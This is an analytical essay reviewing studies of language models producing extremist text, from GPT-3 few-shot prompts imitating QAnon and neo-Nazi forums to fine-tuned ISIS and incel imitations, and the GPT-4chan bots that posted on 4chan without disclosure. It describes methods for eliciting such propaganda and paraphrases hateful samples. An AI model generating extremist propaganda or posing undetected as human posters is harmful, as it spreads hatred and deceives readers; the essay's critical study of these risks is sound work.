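Suppose that before the examples there is a 0.1% chance that a text about QAnon comes from an extremist forum, and that each slanted example is 20 times as likely to occur there as elsewhere. By Bayes' rule, each example multiplies the odds by 20. The odds begin at 0.001 to 0.999, and after three examples they are

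$$\frac{0.001}{0.999}\times 20^3\approx 8$$

Odds of 8 to 1 correspond to a probability of about 89%. The probability is only 2% after one example and 29% after two, so most of the increase comes after the second example. If a forum member would give a conspiratorial answer to the next question 95% of the time and other writers 1% of the time, the chance of a conspiratorial answer rises from about 1% to about 85%.

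These numbers are invented, and the calculation is valid only if each example adds independent evidence. Three similar examples add less. If the second and third were only five times as likely on the forum given what came before, the probability would end at 33%.

Xie and colleagues had to deal with a further complication, which is that few-shot prompts look odd. Biographies do not jump from one person's nationality to another person's name, so a list of such pairs is improbable as a document of any kind. They proved that inference still finds the right concept θ* as the number of examples grows, as long as every rival concept θ satisfies

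$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}KL_j(\theta^*\|\theta)>\epsilon_{\text{start}}^{\theta}+\epsilon_{\text{delim}}^{\theta}$$

Here *k* is the number of tokens in an example, and each term on the left measures how much the *j*-th token helps to distinguish θ* from θ. The terms on the right measure the confusion caused by the unnatural starts and joins. Longer examples contain more evidence, so a full paragraph of a manifesto should probably identify its source more firmly than a one-line answer. The proof also requires the right concept to appear in the pretraining data. GPT-3 could not infer that a QAnon believer wrote the examples if nothing in its training data resembled such a person's writing.

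Xie and colleagues tested their theory with small models and an artificial dataset, and did not test it on extremist text. The models learned from examples in the prompt and did better with more and longer examples, but this ability depended on the hidden concepts in the training data. Larger models also did better than smaller ones that predicted the pretraining data equally well, which the theory doesn't explain.

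Researchers have not settled whether large models reason this way. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, credits Xie and colleagues with the first Bayesian interpretation and lists several that followed. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) cites the Bayesian interpretation alongside a rival account, in which the model does something like gradient descent, the usual method of training, while it reads the examples. *AutoElicit* (2024) reports evidence that language models violate a rule that Bayesian learners must obey when the order of the data doesn't matter. Under this rule, a learner's prediction after reading its own guesses must equal its prediction before, when averaged over all the guesses it might make. If GPT-3 broke the rule in the QAnon test, its earlier answers could have pushed its later ones further toward the conspiracy theory than the three examples warranted.

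All of these accounts predict that a model will tend to follow its examples, whatever their slant, so none of them makes the result surprising. McGuffie and Newhouse didn't try harmless or opposing examples. The source account is also consistent with the adrenochrome slip, since even on a QAnon forum, someone who asks what adrenochrome is might well get a chemical definition first.

### Forum threads, Russian comments and manifestos

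The other few-shot tests used longer or stranger prompts. One test used a thread from Iron March, a neo-Nazi forum that ran from 2011 to 2017 and produced several violent groups, including Atomwaffen. GPT-3 could not take in a thread that had run for years, so the researchers used a short extract without the forum's formatting. They reported that GPT-3 could continue a thread in the voices of several users and write new opening posts on topics that would have suited the forum.

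The printed posts are hateful, but they are mixed evidence of ideological coherence. In the first thread, one user calls a minority the most destructive force in the world, while another ends by calling the same people mere puppets of a greater power. This would be a contradiction in an essay, but in a thread it reads as two people disagreeing. Forum discussion may therefore be one of the easiest kinds of extremist writing to imitate. In a separate opening post, the user asks why the group opposes something and answers, in effect, that the group doesn't need it. Another post contains misogynistic advice on manipulating women and has no recognisable connection to National Socialism.

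For the Russian test, the researchers gave GPT-3 two authentic antisemitic comments, each with a short English description, then gave it only descriptions and asked for matching comments. They found the results less grammatical than the English ones but still understandable and "ideologically consistent". That description seems too favorable for the seven comments they printed. The one about who the enemy is names nobody and, taken literally, describes someone who opposes humanity's enemies. The comment about who runs the world is clearly antisemitic, although its second half makes little sense. The comments on Crimea and immigration are ones an ordinary nationalist politician might make. The test shows that a slant can carry over into a language other than English, but the slant had weakened considerably by the end of the list.

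Manifestos allow the closest comparison with the 2019 work. The researchers prompted GPT-3 with the opening paragraph of the text that the El Paso attacker published in 2019, and the paper prints three further manifestos, each under a one-line description of its style. The one in the style of the Christchurch attacker is long and consistent and explicitly justifies murder, though it may contain memorised passages. The other two are much milder. One imitates a "sovereign citizen", a follower of a movement that denies the law applies to its members. The writer declares himself free from all laws and all rights, which is odd because the movement is obsessed with its rights. The other calls for a return to life before technology and promises that nobody will have to work all day to get what they need. The descriptions of these two texts mention an attack, but the texts themselves do not.

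The paper's strongest piece of extremist writing is also the one least certain to be GPT-3's own work. In its other outputs, the model reliably matched the format and the speaker's voice in the examples, and usually the enemy, but it called for hostile action less consistently.

### Four criteria and two judges

McGuffie and Newhouse wanted to know whether text like this could help to radicalise people. From earlier research they took four characteristics of radicalising content:

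- It builds a strong group identity out of several viewpoints within a narrow ideology.
- It looks like real participation in a large movement.
- It enables anonymity, which encourages people to take part more often.
- It passes on knowledge and narratives regularly and consistently enough to influence thoughts, feelings and behaviour.

The forum threads fit the first of these well. But anonymity comes from the site where someone posts a text, so a text written by GPT-3 is no more anonymous than one written by hand. A large movement needs many posts over a long time, and the researchers did not produce that. As for influence, the paper follows the Danish security service in defining radicalisation as a psychological process in an individual, but the researchers did not study anyone's psychology.

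The authors judged the outputs themselves. They applied their criteria in two paragraphs, without saying which samples met which criteria. They used no independent raters and gave no counts of how many outputs passed or failed. Because they had chosen the prompts and knew which text came from GPT-3, they were badly placed to judge whether a stranger would think it was genuine. The survey they called for would have been a better test.

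The team also did not directly test its finding that GPT-3 was significantly better than GPT-2 at generating extremist text. It fine-tuned GPT-2 in 2019 and prompted GPT-3 in 2020, so both the model and the method changed. The three QAnon examples would have fitted easily into a GPT-2 prompt, and running them would have taken minutes and shown how much of the improvement came from the newer model.

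The paper gives one reason generated propaganda might fail. Extremists distrust outsiders, and a growing awareness of synthetic text could make them rely more on sources they can verify. But the paper also raises the concern that people who already believe all media lie might be especially easy to reach with a large volume of such text. The study contains no evidence either way.

### How others read the study

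In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), a widely read critique of large language models, Bender, Gebru and colleagues cited the paper's QAnon test as a sign that extremists could easily fill recruitment boards and make newcomers feel surrounded by like-minded people. They also reprinted the start of the Wagner interview as an example of fluent, "seemingly coherent" text. They argued that readers find such text coherent because they assume someone meant something by it and supply the meaning themselves.

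The interview is a better example than they suggest, because Utkin's parliamentary career was invented, which they didn't mention. But the argument is weaker against claims about ideological coherence, since a specialist can check whether the enemies and conclusions in a text fit a doctrine without deciding whether anyone meant them.

Newspapers and websites tended to make the experiment sound more dramatic than it was. Gizmodo Australia (2020) described the researchers as "training" GPT-3 on QAnon content, when they had only put examples in the prompt. Newhouse's tweet that they had "intentionally built a Q bot" probably encouraged this. VentureBeat presented the study as a warning about the coming American election and wrote that GPT-3's manifestos gave instructions on subjects including making weapons. In the paper, that remark describes manifestos in general, and the GPT-3 manifestos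 printed there contain no such instructions.

CREST's guide wrongly says that OpenAI commissioned the study, and Baele repeats the error in a later book chapter, *Generative Artificial Intelligence*. The paper credits only the access program, and OpenAI lists the Middlebury Institute among its academic partners. The confusion may have begun because OpenAI had enlisted the centre to study GPT-2 the year before. Still, the study was not wholly independent of OpenAI, because it required the company's permission.

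The CREST guide also incorrectly says that the researchers prompted GPT-2. They prompted GPT-3, as an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point reports. The mistake credits prompting alone with results from a far larger model and obscures the difference between the 2019 and 2020 methods.

The guide raises a good objection to the paper's main conclusion. McGuffie and Newhouse believed that short prompts were enough to produce text that would pass in far-right communities. CREST argues that an off-the-shelf model cannot mass-produce convincing extremist prose because it will get a movement's in-group language wrong and members will quickly notice, so propagandists would still have to fine-tune the model. The 2020 samples can't settle the question because the only people who assessed them were the two who wrote the prompts.

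## Could specialists tell the output from genuine extremist writing, and was it coherent?

Stéphane Baele, Elahe Naserian and Gabriel Katz tested whether generated extremist text could pass as genuine among people who know the genre well. Their article, *Is AI-Generated Extremism Credible?*, appeared online in 2024, but they had a working paper by 2022, and the CREST guide summarises its results. The judges were academics who had published peer-reviewed analyses of either Islamic State (ISIS) magazines or forum posts by incels, an online subculture of men who blame women for their own lack of sexual relationships. They had studied both the communities and their language, so they were a much tougher audience than the newspaper readers in most studies of credibility.

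### A fine-tuned model and an editor

According to Baele and Brace, the team fine-tuned GPT-3 in 2022 with deliberately limited time and resources. At the time, OpenAI let customers fine-tune only the original GPT-3 models, which had no alignment training. The experiment therefore resembles CTEC's 2019 work, but with a far larger model.

The researchers wanted the most credible text that an extremist group could realistically get, so they used a "human-machine team", an idea from *Truth, Lies, and Automation*, a 2021 CSET report by Buchanan, Lohn and colleagues. In this approach, a person prepares the model's input and decides what output to keep. They generated thousands of texts this way in the styles of ISIS, incels and American white supremacists.

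CREST reports that a lot of the output was "junk", meaning it was obviously not credible. Most of the rest became credible only after someone who knew the group's language made small corrections, for example to geography. A small minority was highly credible without changes. The model was usually good at choosing insulting names for out-groups and telling short stories, but longer texts needed more correction. The team thought a larger fine-tuning collection would reduce the junk, but that a group with realistic resources would always get some.

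A propagandist could probably tolerate a lot of unusable output. Suppose, using invented figures, that it takes 20 minutes to write a paragraph, 30 seconds to read a generated one and three minutes to correct it. If half the output is junk, each usable paragraph takes two readings and one correction, or four minutes. If 90% is junk, it takes eight minutes. Generation stops saving time when about 97% is junk. The corrections also require less expertise than they seem to, because an extremist group's own members know its language. CREST accordingly sees the main danger in economies of scale.

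Extremists do not yet use generative AI systematically, even though it can produce text cheaply. In his later chapter, Baele still describes their use of it as "sporadic and disjointed".

### What the 87% counts

In the first of two tasks, the experts sorted texts into ISIS and non-ISIS, or incel and non-incel, without knowing that a model had written some of them. In the second, they knew that some of the texts were generated. The best-known result comes from the first task. CREST reports that the experts attributed fake ISIS paragraphs to ISIS in 87% of evaluations, one percentage point more than for genuine ISIS paragraphs.

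The 87% should be compared with the 86% of evaluations that recognised genuine ISIS paragraphs, rather than with the 50% expected from a coin toss. The experts were separating ISIS texts from others, not looking for fakes, so a fake only had to look more like ISIS than like the other texts. The difficulty of that task depends on what the other texts were, which CREST doesn't describe. It can take close knowledge of doctrine to tell ISIS writing from al-Qaeda's, but almost none to tell it from a newspaper.

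The one-point gap is probably noise. Neither CREST nor the article's abstract gives the number of experts or texts. If 20 experts had each judged five fake paragraphs, the 95% confidence interval around 87% would run from about 80% to 94%, and it would be wider if some experts tended to accept everything. Still, it is plausible that a fake could seem more genuine than the real thing. In an experiment described in PsyPost's *Voters find AI-generated debate answers more authentic than real political speech*, participants rated machine-written answers as more authentic than the public figures' real answers, even when they saw the two side by side. A machine-written text that is typical of its genre may look more genuine than a real but eccentric one.

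The second task was a harder test of the fake texts, and CREST says the experts did only slightly better than chance and had little confidence in their answers. CREST gives no figures for the incel posts, but the abstract of *Is AI-Generated Extremism Credible?* reports high credibility scores for both kinds of text.

Baele and Brace describe the result more strongly, writing that experts were "incapable of distinguishing" the fakes from genuine texts, and they include white supremacist writing among the successes. But the experts did slightly better than chance, so they could distinguish the texts a little. The survey covered only ISIS and incel texts. The team also generated white supremacist text but did not show it to these experts.

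### Which texts reached the experts?

The team selected the survey texts at random, but CREST doesn't explain whether they drew them before or after discarding the junk and making corrections. The second task gives a clue. Suppose that half the texts were genuine, that a share *j* of the fakes was junk, and that the experts spotted all the junk and guessed about everything else. Their accuracy would then be

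$$\frac12\cdot\frac12+\frac12\left(j+\frac{1-j}{2}\right)=\frac12+\frac{j}{4}$$

If "slightly better than guessing" means 55%, then 20% of the fakes were obvious junk, or less if the experts had any success with the better fakes. That is low for a model that produced "a lot" of obvious junk, so the team probably removed some of it before drawing the sample.

The first task is less informative about this, because an expert who didn't suspect a machine might have taken a garbled paragraph full of ISIS vocabulary for a bad translation of ISIS writing.

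If the experts saw cleaned output, the 87% measures what the model and its editor achieved together. Suppose that out of 1,000 texts, 500 are junk, 450 need corrections and 50 are good as they stand. If an editor discards the junk and corrects the 450, then 87% of the remaining 500 texts, or 435, would pass. Without an editor, about 44 of the 50 good texts would pass, plus any of the uncorrected texts that convinced the experts. The reported figure would be 87% even if the model could produce a convincing text by itself only about 4% of the time.

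The first number is the relevant one for anyone worried about what a propaganda office could do. But it is a poor measure of how readily a model produces such text, because the editor has removed most of the failures before anyone counts them.

### Credibility and persuasion

The survey also didn't test whether the texts changed anyone's mind, and scholars who have spent years reading ISIS magazines would be poor subjects for that.

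Researchers have measured persuasion mainly with more ordinary political messages. In *Truth, Lies, and Automation*, Buchanan and colleagues had GPT-3 write short messages about sanctions on China. As in the ISIS survey, people picked the best output before respondents saw it. The share of respondents who opposed sanctions doubled after they read five of the messages. Baele and Brace cite the report as evidence that people working with GPT-3 outperform people working alone. The report left open how potential followers would respond to GPT-3's imitations of Q.

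Goldstein, Chao and colleagues came closer to testing the model by itself in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024). They took real articles from covert foreign propaganda campaigns and had the original GPT-3, without fine-tuning, write articles making the same claims. The prompt contained a sentence or two stating the claim, and unrelated propaganda articles as examples of style. About 24% of American respondents who had read no article agreed with the claims, compared with about 47% of those who read the real propaganda and about 44% of those who read GPT-3's articles. GPT-3's articles were more persuasive when a person improved the prompts or weeded out poor articles, and under some conditions they were as persuasive as the originals.

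A pretrained model given a few examples could be nearly as persuasive as professional propagandists. But the articles were mostly about American foreign policy. They weren't written to persuade readers to join a movement or accept violence against a group of people, which would take a much larger change of mind than agreeing with a claim about Syria.

A more recent experiment measured persuasion and credibility separately. PsyPost's *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility* reports that 880 American adults read articles about the invasion of Ukraine from a propaganda site, published either before or after the site began using AI. They rated how much they agreed with the article's thesis and how credible the site seemed. Neither rating differed significantly between the groups, but with about 440 people in each group and a yes-or-no question, a difference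 of up to about seven percentage points could easily have gone undetected.

The two ratings can also differ for the same text. Incels might recognise a plain moral argument as an outsider's work, yet an unhappy teenager who has never visited their forum might find it more persuasive than a post full of slang. One preprint, *LLMs Can Fuel Extremist Attitudes Using Universal Moral Framings*, tests short model-written arguments of roughly this kind, and its title claims an effect. If that effect holds up, a propagandist who wants to reach newcomers may not need text that experts would mistake for genuine.

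### Four levels of coherence

A text can also be credible without being coherent. Real extremist writing often rambles and contradicts itself, and a good imitation will do the same. Conversely, a tightly argued essay in the wrong vocabulary would be coherent but would not pass for an insider's work.

It helps to grade coherence at four levels. Consider again the invented movement that blames millers for ruining a river.

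- **Vocabulary:** The text uses the movement's words in their proper senses.
- **Sentence:** Each sentence is grammatical and means something.
- **Argument:** The sentences support one another. The text doesn't condemn the millers at the start and clear them at the end.
- **Doctrine:** The claims, enemies and conclusions are the ones the movement holds. A well-argued plea to compensate the millers and let them stay would pass at the level of argument and fail here.

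The levels don't always build on one another. A single sentence can agree with a doctrine without containing any argument, as most of GPT-3's answers in the voice of a QAnon believer did. The level of argument matters only in texts long enough to have one, and many extremist texts are too short. *IYKYK* (de Kock, Riabi and colleagues, 2026), which uses a collection of 19.4 million posts from two extremist forums, gives a typical post length of 44 characters, or about eight words, on the forum Incels and 185 characters on the white supremacist forum Stormfront. A model can therefore produce a convincing incel post with the right slang and one intelligible sentence, but a paragraph of an ISIS magazine requires more, and a manifesto requires more still.

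Q's messages are also easy to imitate. They were deliberately cryptic and often written as questions, so readers expect gaps and fill them in. GPT-3's success at imitating them is therefore good evidence that it can copy a style, but almost no evidence that it can produce a coherent argument.

### Do models know the slang?

The CREST guide predicted that off-the-shelf models would fail on vocabulary. De Kock and colleagues tested how well seven models interpreted the slang of Incels and Stormfront. All seven had been trained to follow instructions and dated from before 2025, so the results don't cover models that were only pretrained or the best current models.

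In one test, Meta's Llama 3.3 had to define words that specialists had confirmed as in-group language, and doctoral researchers in sociology who study the communities involved graded the definitions. For Incels, 44.7% of the definitions were correct when the model had no context, and 90.3% were correct when it saw ten posts containing the word. The model also made serious mistakes in translating one incel post, where it took a word for suicide to mean forming a romantic relationship and read a phrase for mass murder as a description of rage or distress.

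In another test, the models had to decide which of 3,050 candidate words for each forum were in-group language. The best F1 scores were 80.0% for Incels and 64.4% for Stormfront. F1 combines precision *P*, the share of flagged words that are really in-group language, and recall *R*, the share of in-group words that the model flags:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

These two scores are not directly comparable. The preprint of *IYKYK* (de Kock, Talat and colleagues, 2025) reports that the specialists accepted 1,401 of the candidates for Incels and 399 for Stormfront. A program that flagged every word would have perfect recall and an F1 of 63% for Incels and 23% for Stormfront. The best model's F1 was 17 points higher than that on Incels and 41 points higher on Stormfront. The models may therefore recognise Stormfront's slang better than the raw scores suggest.

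Incels build new words from a small stock of parts, seven of which account for 570 of the 1,401 accepted words. A model that has learned the parts can infer the meaning of a word that wasn't in its training data, and could presumably coin new ones that other incels would understand.

These findings partly support CREST's objection. A model with no context misses more than half of one forum's slang, which de Kock and colleagues suggest is because developers typically remove toxic language from pretraining data. But giving the model a few genuine posts closed most of the gap without fine-tuning, so CREST's view that a convincing imitation requires fine-tuning may be too strong, at least for short posts. Those posts always contained the word in question, however, so a propagandist relying on examples would need enough of them to cover the terms he wanted.

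A model may also use a term correctly without being able to define it, as people often do with slang, if its examples or training texts show where the term usually goes. The fine-tuned GPT-3 put its insults in the right places.

### How far up did each study get?

CTEC's keyword and topic measures in 2019 assessed only vocabulary, and its published samples show that GPT-2 sometimes failed at every higher level. Later studies had more success, but mostly with shorter texts or more human help.

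| Study | Length of text | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| CTEC, fine-tuned GPT-2 | Several joined passages | Vocabulary; sentences in most samples; argument and doctrine unreliable |
| McGuffie and Newhouse, prompted GPT-3 | Single answers, threads, manifestos | Sentences in English; doctrine in many one-line answers, with slips |
| Buchanan and colleagues, prompted GPT-3 | Short messages in the style of Q | Vocabulary and sentence |
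| *Is AI-Generated Extremism Credible?*, fine-tuned GPT-3 | Forum posts and magazine paragraphs | Vocabulary and sentence, probably after human selection |
| De Kock and colleagues, aligned models | Single words and posts | Vocabulary, in understanding only |

The expert survey asked ISIS specialists to say where a text came from, which they could do from vocabulary and tone without checking its claims. Some may have noticed when a paragraph got the group's beliefs wrong, but the task didn't require it. The finding that quality fell with length also suggests problems with the arguments, which the survey's short texts would largely have hidden.

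Reader ratings of coherence don't solve the problem either, because an answer can stay on topic and still contradict its supposed speaker's beliefs. In the debate experiment, participants rated the machine-written answers as more coherent than the real ones, and according to PsyPost, the researchers noted that the machine was particularly good at staying on topic.

A test of whether specialists notice errors in doctrine would be fairly easy to design. Researchers could take genuine paragraphs and change one essential thing, such as the enemy or the conclusion, while keeping the vocabulary. If specialists attributed the altered paragraphs to ISIS as readily as the originals, their acceptance of generated paragraphs wouldn't show that the doctrine was right. The debate researchers used a control of this general kind when they paired real answers with the wrong speakers. For extremist text,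 the nearest thing to a check on doctrine is still the CTEC researchers' reading of their own output.

### Original or copied?

Coherent output is evidence of a model's ability only if the model did not copy it from its training data, because the argument and doctrine in a copied passage came from the person who wrote it.

This problem affects the most violent text in the paper by McGuffie and Newhouse, a manifesto in the style of the man who attacked two mosques in Christchurch in March 2019. It gives his age, country of birth and family background in the first person, and it appears to overlap heavily with the document he published. GPT-3 may have memorised that document, since its web data ran up to 2019. The researchers may also have supplied the passage as an example, instead of GPT-3 writing it.

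The paper's wording doesn't establish whether the Christchurch text was an output or part of the prompt. The main text describes prompting GPT-3 with the first paragraph of the El Paso attacker's manifesto and getting a series of polemics in return, which would make the Christchurch text an output. But the sample's heading refers to a few-shot prompt with "manifestos" in the plural, which would fit a prompt containing both attackers' texts. The paper uses bold type to mark human writing, but the formatting is too unreliable to settle the question. In the Russian sample, for instance, one line of the prompt begins with a stray typesetting command where the bold type should be.

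If the Christchurch text was part of the prompt, the only manifestos GPT-3 wrote were the mild sovereign-citizen and anti-technology ones. The paper would then contain no manifesto by GPT-3 that explicitly justifies murder, even though its prompt included two that do. If GPT-3 recited the text from memory, the output was certainly extremist propaganda, but GPT-3 didn't compose it, and it gives a propagandist little that he couldn't get by copying the original.

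A search for long shared passages would usually reveal memorisation. Two writers in the same genre will often share a phrase, but the chance of a match falls quickly as the passage gets longer. Even if a model had a 30% chance of producing each next word of a document it had never seen, its chance of matching 30 words in a row would be about 2 in 10 quadrillion (0.3³⁰). Matches of that length are almost always copied from the training data or the prompt. Near-copies are harder to catch because a few changed words break up the matching passage.

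The same question applies to the expert survey. Its genuine paragraphs came from the texts the team had used to fine-tune GPT-3, and CREST doesn't mention a search for copied passages in the fakes. An expert who attributed a copied paragraph to ISIS would have been right about its author, but the survey would have counted the answer as a mistake. The errors in the output are some evidence that the model wasn't only reciting ISIS magazines. If it had been, it would have reproduced their geography too, and the team's specialist would have had less to correct.

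## What did GPT-4chan and later models trained on extremist posts show?

In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher with a popular YouTube channel, revealed in a video that he had fine-tuned a model on posts from /pol/, the "Politically Incorrect" board of the anonymous forum 4chan, where racism, antisemitism and misogyny are common. He had then let the model, which he called GPT-4chan, post on the same board for several days without telling anyone. Unlike the specialists in the expert survey, the board's readers didn't know they were part of a test. He published the model alongside the video.

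Kilcher built GPT-4chan from GPT-J, a pretrained model with 6 billion weights from the research group EleutherAI. The name is misleading, because OpenAI had not yet released GPT-4. Baele writes that GPT-4chan is based on GPT-3, but this is also wrong. Anyone could download and retrain GPT-J, so Kilcher didn't need permission. Vee (2022), in *Automated Trolling*, cites a critic who told him that OpenAI would have banned him for trying the same thing with GPT-3.

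### 15,000 posts or 30,000?

Kilcher trained his model on a public dataset that Antonis Papasavva and colleagues had released in 2020 to help researchers study 4chan. It contains about 134.5 million posts from 2016 to 2019, in roughly 3.3 million threads. (Vee gives its size as 134 million posts in one place and 3.5 million in another; the smaller number is probably a slip.) Kilcher had far more text than CTEC, which had fine-tuned GPT-2 on a few manifestos, speeches and books per ideology, and his came from a huge number of anonymous people. He also kept the structure of the threads, which let the model learn how users reply to one another.

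Kilcher began with a single bot, whose posts appeared with a Seychelles flag because the board shows a country flag beside each post. After 48 hours many users had worked out that it was a bot, and Kilcher switched it off. For the last 24 of those hours he had also been running nine other bots. According to The Next Web, the bots together wrote more than 15,000 posts that day, over 10% of everything on the board. This fits the board's usual traffic of around 150,000 posts a day. Kilcher then improved the bots and ran them for another day, which brought the total to more than 30,000 posts in about 7,000 threads. Reports differ because some give the 15,000 posts from one day and others give the 30,000 from the whole experiment.

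### What users noticed

Baele writes that users took a long time to realise what was happening, and treats this as evidence that the posts were highly credible. The details of the case don't support that inference well.

Users quickly noticed the Seychelles bot, mainly because of how it behaved. Nine or ten bots made 15,000 posts a day, or about one per minute each, around the clock. Few people on the board would have had a Seychelles flag, so readers could see that the posts came from one source. According to The Next Web, the biggest clue was the large number of replies with no text. Real users also leave the text blank, but they normally attach a picture, which the bot couldn't do. The model had probably learned to post blank replies from its training data, where a picture-only post would look empty.

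Some users thought the poster was a bot, while others suspected undercover government officials, whom users of the board regard as a constant threat. Andrey Kurenkov (2022) notes in The Gradient that even after users decided the poster was a bot, they didn't mention language models. Their suspicions were about who was posting, so they are weak evidence of whether the text itself seemed wrong.

The bot's eventual discovery doesn't prove that its posts were unconvincing, either. If only one post in 500 looked unmistakably machine-made, a bot writing 1,500 posts a day would produce three such posts daily, while a person posting ten times a day with the same error rate would produce one about every 50 days. How long an account goes undetected therefore depends on how much it posts and whether readers can link its posts together, as well as on how believable each post is.

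The other nine bots are better evidence that the model's posts were credible, because Kilcher's impression was that most users didn't notice them. However, he didn't measure this. Many posts on /pol/ are strange, short or off topic, so a strange reply from a model wouldn't stand out. Users may also have scrolled past the bots' posts without forming any opinion of them.

Kilcher told a reporter that the Seychelles poster made "somewhat incoherent statements about themselves". One would expect this if the model wrote each reply from the current thread, with no record of its posts in other threads. A bot could then post as a student in one thread and as a grandfather in the next, though each post might be convincing on its own.

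Kilcher could have run a controlled test by collecting real and generated replies to the same posts, removing the flags and times, and asking regular users which were which. Kurenkov reports that messages on Kilcher's Discord server show he planned a paper on the experiment as a kind of Turing test, but he abandoned it.

### The argument over the release

Kilcher published the trained model on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, along with a website where anyone could try it. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, an AI safety researcher at the University of Adelaide, objected that no ethics board would have approved the experiment. Its subjects hadn't consented, and some were probably minors or members of the groups the posts attacked.

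Hugging Face first restricted access to the model, using a feature its staff had rushed to finish, and soon disabled downloads entirely. By then people had downloaded it more than 1,400 times. Clément Delangue, the company's chief executive, called the posting experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate" in a message quoted by Fortune (2022), and said the company would probably have tried to discourage it. Another employee confirmed that Kilcher had contacted the company before uploading the model, and said it should probably have asked him to wait. The two statements are compatible if Kilcher mentioned the upload but not the bots.

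On 21 June, the Stanford computer scientist Percy Liang and political scientist Rob Reich published a statement condemning the deployment. By 5 July it had 360 signatures, according to AI Business' *AI community condemns YouTuber's language model prank*. Liang and Reich accepted that researchers could have good reasons to train a model on toxic text, such as learning to detect it, but objected that Kilcher had used the model to deceive people on a public forum and add to the hatred there.

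Kilcher called the project a prank and said users of /pol/ expect bots and vile language. He repeatedly asked his critics for a concrete instance of harm, or even a likely one that GPT-2, GPT-J or a simple text-matching program couldn't have caused. He also pointed out that he hadn't released the code that did the posting.

He was unreasonable to demand a documented victim a few days after the release. Kurenkov compares this to publishing a toolkit for spreading malware and then pointing out that nobody has reported an attack yet. The comparison of GPT-4chan with existing tools is a better argument, because CTEC had already shown that a small team could fine-tune GPT-2 on extremist material in hours, and both the dataset and GPT-J were public. Kurenkov correctly replies that GPT-4chan still saves a would-be harasser the work of training a model, but how much this matters depends on whether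 training was the main obstacle.

Some observers objected more to the statement than to the experiment. Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?* called it "unnecessary pitchfork behaviour" towards a single independent researcher. Vee objected that most of the signatories worked at universities and large companies but wrote on behalf of "the AI community". Free models and datasets now let people outside those institutions do this work, and no ethics board reviews what they do.

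Kurenkov thought that GPT-4chan could be useful to researchers but that Kilcher could have sent it to those who asked. Kilcher's *GPT-4chan*, the model's documentation page, suggests one such use, which is detecting toxic text. It involves calculating how probable a text *x* is under the fine-tuned model and under the original one:

$$\text{score}(x)=\ln p_{\text{GPT-4chan}}(x)-\ln p_{\text{GPT-J}}(x)$$

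If a sentence is eight times as probable under GPT-4chan, its score is ln 8, or about 2.1. Taking the difference in log probabilities removes whatever makes a sentence probable in English generally, such as common words, and leaves what is typical of /pol/. The score therefore measures resemblance to the board, so even a harmless joke in the board's slang would get a high score.

### Was GPT-4chan more truthful than GPT-3?

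Kilcher claimed that his "horrible, terrible model" was more truthful than any other GPT. He based this on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions about which many people hold false beliefs. A question might ask what happens to people who crack their knuckles a lot. The true answer would be "nothing in particular", and a popular false one would be "they get arthritis". In the simplest version of the test, software calculates the probability the model assigns to each of several answers, and the model gets a point if the true answer has the highest probability.

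GPT-4chan scored 22.5% on this version. The largest GPT-3 model scored 21%, according to HyperAI's *Truthfulqa*, a collection of benchmark results, and GPT-J also scored slightly below GPT-4chan. All three did worse than random guessing, which would score 22.6%. People often write down popular misconceptions, so a pretrained model can assign a higher probability to the false answer than to the true one.

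The gap between GPT-4chan and GPT-3 is about a dozen questions out of 817. With that many questions, a score near 22% has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, which is as large as the gap. According to the documentation page, GPT-4chan "significantly" outperformed the others, but the page's table marks a difference as significant if it exceeds one standard error, about half the usual threshold.

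Kurenkov's explanation is that fine-tuning made GPT-J forget some of the misconceptions it had learned and answer more randomly, which raises a score that begins below chance. He adds that fine-tuning on random strings would have worked even better. We can check how far this goes. If the model now answers a share *r* of the questions at random and the rest as before,

$$\text{new score}=(1-r)\times\text{old score}+r\times 22.6\%$$

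If GPT-J had started at an assumed 20%, it would have to answer about 96% of the questions at random to reach 22.5%. That seems like too much forgetting for a model that could still follow a political discussion. But if luck accounted for 1.5 points of the gain, the model would need to answer only about 38% at random, so forgetting and luck together could easily produce the result.

GPT-4chan's smaller size may also have helped it beat GPT-3. Small versions of GPT-3 did better than large ones on this benchmark, so a model with 6 billion weights might beat one with 175 billion because of its size alone. But size can't explain the gain over GPT-J, because GPT-4chan is a fine-tuned version of GPT-J with the same number of weights.

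GPT-4chan also did better when it had to write its own answers. In this task, the benchmark counts an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a model could score well by refusing to answer, making irrelevant remarks or changing the subject to insult the questioner. A version of GPT-3 scored the answers, and it had probably not been trained to score anything like /pol/ posts.

Sources disagree about how seriously Kilcher meant the claim. Vee says he made a compelling criticism of the benchmark, and The Next Web reports that he suggested the benchmark might be flawed. Kurenkov found no place where Kilcher had presented the result as a criticism of the benchmark before people objected to it. Leading models no longer score below chance on TruthfulQA. Papers With Code 2's *Question Answering on TruthfulQA* lists a score of 59% for GPT-4 after alignment training in 2023.

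### The same posts and a newer model

Researchers can check the truthfulness result with a later model, frzr-labs' *Yotsuba*, which is an attempt to rebuild GPT-4chan with better technology. The developers took Qwen 2.5, a model with about 7 billion weights that the Chinese company Alibaba released in September 2024, and trained it further on more than 2 million threads from a cleaned version of the dataset Kilcher used. They give access only to researchers and safety teams whose identity they can verify. Their licence forbids posting the model's output in public or sending it to people who haven't agreed to receive it.

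Yotsuba's score on TruthfulQA fell from 56.3% to 48.5%. These scores count all the probability a model puts on true answers, so they aren't comparable with GPT-4chan's 22.5%. Training on posts from the same forum seemed to make GPT-4chan more truthful but Yotsuba less so. Yotsuba's developers conclude that exposure to conspiracy theories and satire makes a model worse at selecting facts.

Their other results suggest a simpler explanation, which is that models tend to forget some of what they knew when they learn a large amount of new text. The biggest fall, from 36.3% to 27.8%, was on a set of mathematics problems, which false claims from /pol/ presumably wouldn't affect. Most of the other scores fell a little. Qwen 2.5 knew a lot, so forgetting could lower its score on TruthfulQA, while GPT-J was already below chance, so forgetting could only raise its score.

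The developers also used a test of stereotypes, which counts how often a model assigns a higher probability to the more stereotyped of two similar sentences. The rate rose from 66.5% to 68.9%, a small change for a model trained on 2 million threads from a very racist forum. Either the test detects that kind of racism poorly, or the model imitates the forum mostly in text that looks like the forum's. The developers report that Yotsuba consistently reproduces the board's tone, slang and formatting in the threads it generates.

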